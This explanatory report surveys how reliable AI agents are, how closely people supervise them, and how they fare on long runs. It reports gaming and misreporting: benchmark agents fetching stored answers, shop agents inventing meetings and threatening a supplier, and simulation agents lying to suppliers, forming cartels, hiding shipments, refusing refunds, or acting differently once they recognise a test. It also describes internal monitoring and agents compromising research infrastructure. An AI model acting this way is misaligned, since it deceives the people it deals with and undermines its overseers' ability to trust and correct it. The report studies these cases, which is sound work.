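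The published τ-bench accuracies and consistency scores for these three models fit three runs of each task, although the protocol specifies five. For instance, an accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. GPT-5.5 would then have solved 18 or 19 tasks every time and 23 or 24 at least once, while GPT-5.2 would have solved 12 or 13 every time and 18 or 19 at least once.

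The paper reports that consistency hardly improved on τ-bench, but the number of tasks an airline could rely on an agent to complete rose by about half between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Both can be true because the paper's measure scores an agent as highly for failing a task every time as for succeeding every time. The sample is also tiny. One more or one fewer task with mixed results changes the score by 0.03, which is the whole gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. With three runs, the upward bias is also larger, so the agent whose true score is 0.16 would get about 0.44 on average.

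Besides outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues compare the actions an agent takes in different runs, by how often each type of action occurs and by the order of the actions. Agents choose similar types of action from run to run, but the order varies more. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's consistency score was 0.71 for types of action and 0.53 for order. The researchers call this pattern "what but not when" and take it as a sign of limits in planning.

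The order of actions matters to a company because an agent that sometimes charges a card before checking the stock, and sometimes after, causes different problems if it crashes halfway. Variation in order is much weaker evidence about an agent's goals, because an agent can search two websites in either order while looking for the same fact. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varying its route can help an agent get around unexpected obstacles, and suggest that companies that value this flexibility leave this measure out of the score.

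Effort also varies. Gemini models and many Claude models take many more actions on hard GAIA questions than on easy ones, which the paper describes as a "try harder" strategy. Longer questions need more steps anyway, so the extra actions do not prove persistence, but one would not expect them from a system that gives up at the first difficulty. For most models, running time and monetary cost also vary more from one run to the next on harder questions.

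### Rewording the request

The robustness measures are ratios. The score for rewording is an agent's accuracy on requests phrased in sloppier language, divided by its accuracy on the original wording. On GAIA, GPT-5.2 scored 0.73, so it lost about a quarter of its accuracy when the questions were phrased differently but asked for the same thing. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91. Newer models are generally a little better, but the differences between models remain large.

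Rewording does much less harm on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has few valid things to do. "Cancel my flight" and "pls get me off the friday flight" both lead to the same cancellation tool. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can send the agent to different websites, and later steps build on the mistake. An agent that looks robust in a tightly designed customer-service product may therefore be fragile as a general assistant.

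Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or data changed format, but GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its GAIA accuracy when tools failed. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents cope better with technical faults than with casually worded requests.

The design of the fault test partly explains this. In the paper's pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, before passing an error to the agent. All three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Since only a fifth of calls fail initially, the agent sees an error in roughly one call in fifty. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would handle a booking system that stays down all afternoon. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a few of the disruptions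 that agents face at work, and the changes don't include deliberate attacks.

### Knowing when it has failed

An unreliable agent is easier to use if it can flag its own mistakes. The study separates two skills. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate on average. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. The study measures discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and finding the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

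Calibration has clearly improved. Claude 3 Haiku was very overconfident on both τ-bench and GAIA, while the stated confidence of recent models, especially Anthropic's, is much closer to their actual success rates. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench, though from a very low base, and hardly at all on GAIA. Some newer models discriminate less well than their predecessors. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a discrimination score of 0.77 on GAIA, while its more accurate successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.57.

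The second skill matters more to a manager than the first. Suppose an agent handles 80% of cancellations correctly and reports 80% confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which cancellations a person should check. On τ-bench, handing most models' least confident cases to staff would have been little better than handing over cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

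These results depend on asking the agent to rate itself with a number after it has finished. Researchers who can see a model's internal probabilities, or who have labelled examples for training a separate predictor, might get better warnings from the same model. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-rating because ordinary business customers can use it.

### Breaking the rules

Agents also became much better at following rules on τ-bench, where Claude 3 Haiku followed every rule in 36% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 94%. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation there for every model. On GAIA there was little room to improve, because even Claude 3 Haiku followed the rules in 99% of its runs.

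The breaches themselves became only slightly milder. Each run with a violation gets a weight for its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The average weight was 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.6 for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure is based on only about five such runs, so it could easily shift. But it fits the general finding that recent agents break rules much less often, and that serious breaches are rare but still happen.

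Rabanser and colleagues think calibration and rule-following may have improved because AI companies trained for them, though they can't confirm this from outside the companies. If they are right, slow progress on consistency may be due less to a built-in limit of language models than to what developers have chosen to work on.

### How far to trust the scores

Two tests are a narrow basis for claims about agents in general, and their results differ. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The overall score also depends on choices that the team admits are subjective. Judging by how the published sub-scores add up, outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it, while a third comes from robustness, where most models are already near the top. This leaves the score little room to rise, which partly explains why it has grown slowly while accuracy has risen fast. The separate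 measures are better evidence than the overall trend.

The team used one scaffold for each test, and the scaffold can make a large difference to the results. On CORE-Bench, a separate test of scientific programming, Princeton found that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better when the team replaced its own scaffold with one that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The reliability study had a smaller scaffold problem. Before the final version, its GAIA scaffold lacked a component for opening spreadsheets, so agents failed every question with a spreadsheet attached. An agent would have looked perfectly consistent on those questions for a reason unrelated to the model.

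The same audit found that agents could cheat. The folder for each GAIA question also held its answer, and in many runs the agent went straight to a website that hosts copies of the answers. Princeton has since removed the answers and blocked the main sites. The general trend held after these fixes. All the newer models the team then tested were noticeably more accurate, but their reliability improved much more slowly. The tracker still lists 15 agents, none newer than May 2026.

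Rabanser and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each word, to zero, so that it always picks the most likely one. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding errors and the way servers process many requests together. They warn that this setting may make the agents look more reliable than they would be in commercial use, since companies often need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy.

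The temperature setting also affects the comparison between old and new models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not let users change the temperature, so they ran at their makers' default settings. Six of the 15 are reasoning models, and five of those date from 2025 or 2026. If the defaults allow more randomness, the study puts recent models at a disadvantage, and consistency may have improved more than the results suggest.

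### Would enough capability make agents reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the objection that reliability needs no separate study because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that is always right is always consistent, and it can be fully confident every time without being wrong.

The objection has some force even for agents well short of perfect, because good accuracy guarantees a good deal of consistency. For a given average accuracy a, outcome consistency is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task, and its value is then (2a − 1)². At 95% accuracy, outcome consistency therefore cannot fall below 0.81, and the agent would succeed five times in a row on at least 77% of tasks.

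They reply that current agents are far from that point, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve. At 80% accuracy, about the best average in the study, outcome consistency can be as low as 0.36, so agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. On GAIA, for example, one agent with 31% accuracy had an outcome consistency of 0.73, while GPT-5.2, with 33%, had 0.58.

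The second half of the reply is less convincing. Harder tests keep agents from reaching perfect scores, but a fixed job, such as handling an airline's cancellations, does not get harder when the tests do. An agent that keeps getting more accurate at a fixed job will eventually have to become consistent as well, and the slow progress that the study measured would then be temporary.

However, consistency is the only part of reliability that the formula guarantees. An agent that is right 95% of the time on neatly worded requests may do much worse on hurried ones, and its accuracy doesn't show whether its errors are misspelt names or refunds to the wrong customer. According to Rabanser and colleagues, whether an agent is reliable enough depends on how people use it. One that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable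 when it works on its own.

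## How closely do people supervise agents at work, and why?

Companies decide how far an agent may go before someone checks its work, so the amount of checking doesn't necessarily measure the agent's ability. Researchers have studied supervision by asking the people who build and run agents and by analysing logs of agents in use. With both methods, they found short runs and frequent human involvement in 2025 and early 2026. These methods provide less information about the reasons.

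### What builders report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account from builders. Between April and November 2025, the team interviewed the engineers behind 20 agent systems and surveyed 306 practitioners online. The main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so each figure is based on fewer than 86 answers.

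Sixty builders reported how many steps their agent takes before a person has to intervene. Of these, 68% said ten or fewer, and 47% said fewer than five. Ten steps would be enough for Mei Davis's refund but not for a month of bookkeeping.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had also laid out the agent's steps in advance. One AI agent for insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, in that order. It works freely only within each stage. Just one team let its agent explore without such a plan, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. Many of these products are closer to what Anthropic calls workflows than to agents, so their short runs partly reflect how programmers built them.

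Of the 31 builders who described how they check outputs, 74% rely on people, such as experts or the agent's own users. About half use a second language model as a judge, often alongside people. The 74% covers checks during development as well as in live use, so it is not the share of agents' output that people review.

The paper names reliability as the builders' main obstacle, but the survey evidence for this is weak. Twenty-nine builders ranked five categories of difficulty, and 11 of them (38%) put "core technical performance" first. That category includes reliability and robustness, but also speed, scale and computing resources. The interviews are stronger evidence. Teams described errors that multiplied as tasks became more complex, and some kept an old model running because a newer one broke their agent.

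Pan and colleagues recruited largely through events and their own professional networks, and they studied systems that had reached real users. The sample leaves out companies that tried an agent and gave up, so its agents are probably more reliable than agents in general. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed measures of how common each practice is.

### What the logs show

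Logs don't depend on people's own accounts of what they do, though the largest published set comes from a company that sells agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions of the coding agent Claude Code and 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public interface. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the raw data, so they used Claude to classify it.

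Claude Code works in turns, each of which lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn takes about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic acknowledges that duration is a rough guide to autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner.

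By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic thinks this is because newcomers approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On Staufer and colleagues' scale, users move from approver towards observer as they gain experience.

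Among the tool calls from other companies' software, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude sometimes classified a call as involving a person when none was involved, so the true share is probably lower. But a company may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where running the code catches many mistakes with little effort. Law firms and hospitals have no such test, and their staff may supervise agents differently.

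### What managers say

Managers report looser supervision than builders do. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. In another survey, of 3,600 managers at large companies, more than half said they had AI that could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval. But that survey also covered predictive analytics and older kinds of process automation, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026).

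Yet Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports that 77% of companies in a third survey said they hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without a person approving it. These answers need not conflict, because a company that lets an agent reset passwords but not change a firewall could truthfully say yes to both questions.

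Managers may also not know what their agents do. In the survey of 1,100, 84% said they could see how AI uses their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

### Supervision inside the laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual users of agents because they have expert staff and the newest models. Both published figures on their own research in September 2026, and outsiders have not verified those figures.

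OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that researchers gave to coding agents, and that would take a person four to eight hours, involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged success, and the analysis leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The figure does not separate interventions that rescued a failing run from those in which a researcher had a better idea halfway through. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of running time for every workday of human labour, so researchers could hardly have watched all of it.

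Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On the Epoch AI scale it used, "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that none of the measured work reached the top level, at which AI does everything from identifying the problem to deploying the solution. Anthropic compiled these figures from its own work records, including Slack messages. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the company plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees. This might eventually let others check such numbers.

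The same release shows that people do little of the monitoring themselves. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software screened every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person, as Mint reports. Someone supervising a task that Claude "leads" may judge the result without having seen most of the steps.

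### Four reasons to supervise

A shop might make a clerk approve every refund because the agent gets refunds wrong. It might also have reasons that aren't about the agent: a wrong refund is expensive, nobody has updated the procedure since clerks handled refunds alone, or the manager wants a say in who gets one.

Errors and their cost are hard to separate, as a small calculation shows. Let p be the chance that the agent makes a mistake, L the loss if it does, q the chance that a reviewer catches it and c the cost of a review. Reviewing pays when

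p × q × L > c

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to issue refunds, and each mistake loses the full refund. Having a clerk review a refund costs $1 and catches 80% of mistakes. For $50 refunds, reviewing is worth the money only if the agent errs more than once in 40 refunds. For $5,000 refunds, it is worth the money if the agent errs more than once in 4,000. Someone who sees the clerk checking $50 refunds can therefore infer that the shop thinks the agent is fairly unreliable. They can infer almost nothing from checks on $5,000 refunds, because it would make sense to check even a very good agent.

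People may supervise agents because agents make mistakes. The best evidence for this explanation would be a record of how often a review changes the outcome. If a clerk overturns one in ten of an agent's refunds, the agent's errors justify the clerk's review. A company could also put a more reliable model into the same job, with the same sums at stake, and see whether its staff check the work less.

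The existing data don't quite show why people supervise agents. When Anthropic studied why people interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. A correction suggests that the agent made a mistake, but missing context may be something the user forgot to mention. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports that 55% of 1,754 business and government leaders surveyed named agents' reliability or judgment among their top three barriers to deployment. This is evidence of what leaders believe, and EY is a consultancy with an interest in the subject.

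In the logs, supervision did not simply rise with the risk of failure, which fits this explanation badly. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where one would expect agents to fail more. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks.

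**Companies may supervise agents because errors are costly or legally risky.** To test this, we can compare how a company supervises the same agent on low-stakes and high-stakes versions of the same job. If the agent can refund $20 alone but needs a person's approval to refund $2,000, the stakes explain the approval requirement. A change in the law would also be a good test, since it would alter the consequences of a mistake without changing the agent.

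Companies seem to give agents less freedom when the stakes are higher. In EY's survey, 83% of respondents used agents for low-risk internal work such as searching documents, but only 21% let them initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. These tasks also differ in difficulty, so stakes may not explain the whole gap. Six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let their agents read but not change anything. One of these agents diagnoses faults and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Narayanan claims that an agent cannot yet be general-purpose, high-stakes and automated all at once.

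The law can require supervision no matter how well an agent performs. Raghu Nandakumara, of the security company Illumio, told Help Net Security that regulators and courts have consistently held the organisation that deploys an agent responsible for what the agent does. He also said that British and Australian financial regulators expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes.

A mistake does less harm if people can undo it, even if the agent itself is unchanged. EY found that 6% of organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Among these, 54% trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the rest. EY notes that this is a correlation, and more confident companies may have built better controls.

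People may supervise agents closely because organisations change slowly. A long gap between when a company had good evidence that an agent could work alone and when it changed its rules would support this explanation. So would a comparison of two companies that run the same agent on the same work, if the older one still required approvals that the newer one never introduced.

In his Seoul keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as a precedent. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. They took 40 years to learn that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line. Companies today show some signs of similar difficulty. In the survey about IT operations, only 41% considered their IT environment ready for autonomous operation, and the obstacles included skills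 gaps, resistance to change, security and compliance.

Many teams also couldn't tell when it would be safe to stop checking their agents' work. Three quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark (a set of test tasks with known answers) and relied on user feedback, expert review and comparisons in live use. Such teams supervise an agent because they haven't measured its error rate, whatever that rate is.

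The survey of 1,100 decision-makers also suggests that many companies moved too quickly rather than too slowly, since 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

**People want to steer.** To tell whether this is why people supervise an agent, an observer would have to look at what they do when they step in, and whether they still step in when the agent's work is already correct. For example, a manager who rejects a correct refund because she would rather offer the customer a replacement is steering.

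In the Claude Code logs, people sometimes interrupted because they wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Often only the user can make that choice, however capable the model is. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may remain a deliberate design principle. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, separately from how capable it is.

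No published data set shows how much supervision each of the four explanations accounts for. The risk of costly errors seems to be the best supported explanation, since the limits described in interviews and surveys are tightest where an agent could do expensive damage. The agents' own failures matter too, but nobody has published the share of reviews that change anything, which would be the simplest measure of how much they matter.

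### Does supervision loosen over time?

People approve fewer steps individually as they gain experience, at least with Claude Code, but the logs do not prove that experience is the cause. People who dislike the tool rarely reach 750 sessions, and people who reach that point are often using a better model by then. Some of the change may also come from users discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start, since the product asks for approval by default.

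The evidence is mixed on whether people supervise agents less because the models have improved. The longest Claude Code turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and trials that leave agents running with little help test it more directly. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The models and the staff's skill in using them probably both improved in those months.

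The rise from under 1% to 26% of Anthropic's research in half a year is harder to explain by experience alone, since the staff were already heavy users. It is also too fast to fit the slow organisational change Narayanan describes, though a company that builds agents is the most likely exception to his pattern.

Supervision can also tighten. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two VentureBeat surveys of companies that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% allowed agents to make some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. In August, the share was 56%. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered the surveys.

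The success rates of OpenAI's agents on researchers' tasks generally rose from January to July, and then the company restricted the agents sharply. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with significant new restrictions. On 7 August it confined its Astra model to higher-security environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. More reliable performance would not have been a reason to lift the August restriction.

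## What happens when agents run for days or weeks with little help?

Issuing a refund takes a few minutes, which is too short to show whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal. Longer runs are a harder test, partly because of memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a week of work produces far more text than that. The scaffold has to cut or summarise the history, or the agent has to keep notes, so an instruction the model read on Monday may be missing by Thursday.

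A long run can fail because the agent drifted from its goal, kept the goal but lacked the skill to reach it, or had memory or tools that failed. These causes can overlap, since an agent may drift when it loses its instructions. Controlled experiments on goal drift separate the causes better than the runs described here, where researchers mostly have to infer the cause from logs. But the runs described here are closer to the work companies want agents to do.

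### A shop in an office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered its customers, Anthropic employees, over Slack. It could search the web, keep notes, and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and secretly played the wholesaler.

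The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it quoted prices without research. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. These mistakes seem to come from poor skill or poor tools, and they don't show that the agent had stopped trying to run a shop.

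The discounts are harder to explain. The agent offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, and one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It may have forgotten its decision, as Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main problems of this phase. But Anthropic also suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made the agent too ready to grant requests. If so, the agent was consistently pleasing customers instead of making a profit.

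On 31 March the agent described a conversation about restocking with a Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. After employees questioned this, it tried to alert Anthropic's security staff, logged a meeting with them that never happened, and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused this. The agent was clearly wrong about basic facts about itself, but it was still trying to get products to customers.

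Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also had better tools, including a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business now rarely had a losing week, and it opened machines in New York and London.

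Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, so the effect of each is unknown. Anthropic ranks the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. Many of the early losses therefore probably came from missing information, because an agent that can't see what an item cost can sell it at a loss while still trying to make a profit.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price. A steady tendency to please customers, in the model that both agents ran on, would explain this shift from discounts to refunds and credits, while forgetfulness would not.

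The project's two agents strayed from their purpose most clearly at night. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the two had been writing to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence" and congratulating each other on imaginary achievements, without any customer prompting them. Firmer instructions eventually stopped this, so the drift depended at least partly on the scaffold.

Other failures in the second phase came from poor judgment. The agents were ready to sign a contract to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, the shop agent tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. In both cases the agents were trying to serve the business, and people had to stop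 them.

People also gave the shops a lot of other help. Anthropic gave its agent no means of payment, so the agent had to go through a person for every purchase. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses, where Andon Labs staff may order and restock products for a fee if the agent asks.

The agents did much worse when people set out to exploit them. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. An agent that gives way to whoever is talking to it does not pursue its owner's goal robustly, even if it earns a steady profit from honest customers.

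### A simulated year

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, which lets it test many models on the same business with the same tools. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, moves stock into the machine and pays a daily fee of $2. If it fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages without human help. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

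Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) compared several recent models. The table gives each model's average final balance and the conduct Andon Labs reported. Some of that conduct comes from a competitive version of the test, in which several agents run vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
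| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

Grok 4.3, an earlier model, ended the year with $35. Andon Labs observes that the top models tend to get good prices from suppliers and use their tools at a constant rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. The best agents can therefore pursue one goal over thousands of messages, at least when their instructions state it as a single number. This is evidence against the claim that current agents hardly pursue goals, though most jobs don't have such a clear target.

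The lies support the same conclusion. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The competitor matched the false quote. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers into its notes, so the practice could outlast its context window. Andon Labs did not count simple mistakes about prices, which are common. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

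Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model earned much less than the previous Opus and Sonnet models, and that the company found none of the deception it had seen in recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 may have earned less partly because it would not do certain things for money. But honesty does not have to reduce earnings, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying.

Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, for a stranger reason. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 based on a post by Andon Labs, reported in November that the model recognised the simulation as a test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Its suspicions were partly right, because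 the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. The model doesn't seem to have lacked skill or memory. If its suspicions explain the timid trading, its low score is weak evidence of how it would pursue profit in a business it believed was real.

Real businesses have so far been harder for agents than the simulation. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google choose their own business ideas and try to earn money from real customers. In early December 2026 it listed 15 businesses, including one that printed funeral programmes and one that sold Christmas products. Together they had made 12 sales, and each had lost between $18 and $503. New businesses started by people often lose money at first too, so the losses alone don't show what the agents did wrong. But a real business has to find customers who have never heard of it, while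 in the simulation customers come without advertising and demand follows a formula.

### Six days on a research question

Research is another kind of work in which agents have no simple score to aim for. In April 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and many co-authors launched CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on long, messy tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether an agent could do the work of a research team. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

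One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model is used to. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, computing power for experiments, its own machine and open web access. It could start subagents, keep a research log, and send drafts to AI reviewers.

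People stepped in three times, but did not help with the research itself. They fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the five-day deadline by a day after the agents handed in drafts that their own reviewer rated below acceptance, and asked for a clearer rewrite.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. An earlier CRUX agent, running the older Opus 4.6, had already built and released an iPhone app on its own. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow.

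Three of the five failures the researchers identified are mainly failures of skill. The agents judged badly what would count as a publishable result, responded to criticism without imagination, and did not abandon approaches that had failed. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments, with 110 hours left. Neither agent ever started over. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft over many rounds of revision, and they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

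The second agent also changed its goal. It was assigned to design a detector, but after its attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave no option of reporting failure. The agent dropped the part of the assignment that mattered, but it did so openly, and the team found no significant cheating. The agents began with more marketable claims and gave them up when the evidence went against them.

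The fourth failure was poor use of resources. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, this failure comes closest to weak goal-directedness, because the agents left available resources unused. The researchers themselves attribute it to the agents misjudging how much they can do in an hour, because they learned from human writing.

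The fifth was instruction drift. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the agents acknowledged the rules on exploration early on but later ignored them. The researchers blame the way the scaffold condenses the history when the context window fills up. Memory loss probably doesn't explain the rejections, though, because the two papers had the same weaknesses even though the scaffold bug wiped the agent's working context 14 times in one run and five times in the other.

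A repeat of the second question used GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, which kept reminding the model of its goal. Whenever the agent stopped early, the scaffold had another model review the draft and then restarted the agent. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left, but its experiments were still underpowered and it produced nothing novel. Its failure despite this persistence supports the view that skill was the main thing missing.

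Two research questions are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They also say they disagree about whether the failures reflect poor creativity, poor judgment or getting stuck on an early idea. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted its abilities in AI research.

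They cite a similar experiment by the AI Village, in which agents tried to improve a model by further training and poor choice of data was again a main failure. The AI Village is a public project whose agents have also organised live events, according to Wiblin (2026). Wiblin considers such experiments, along with AI-run shops, the best available attempts to measure how agents cope with messy work.

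### Eleven days on half a million lines of code

The most striking success of a long run was the translation of Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code that developers download more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes using Claude to translate all 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, and he estimates that a small team would have needed a year. Sumner spent most of those days watching the output and correcting the process.

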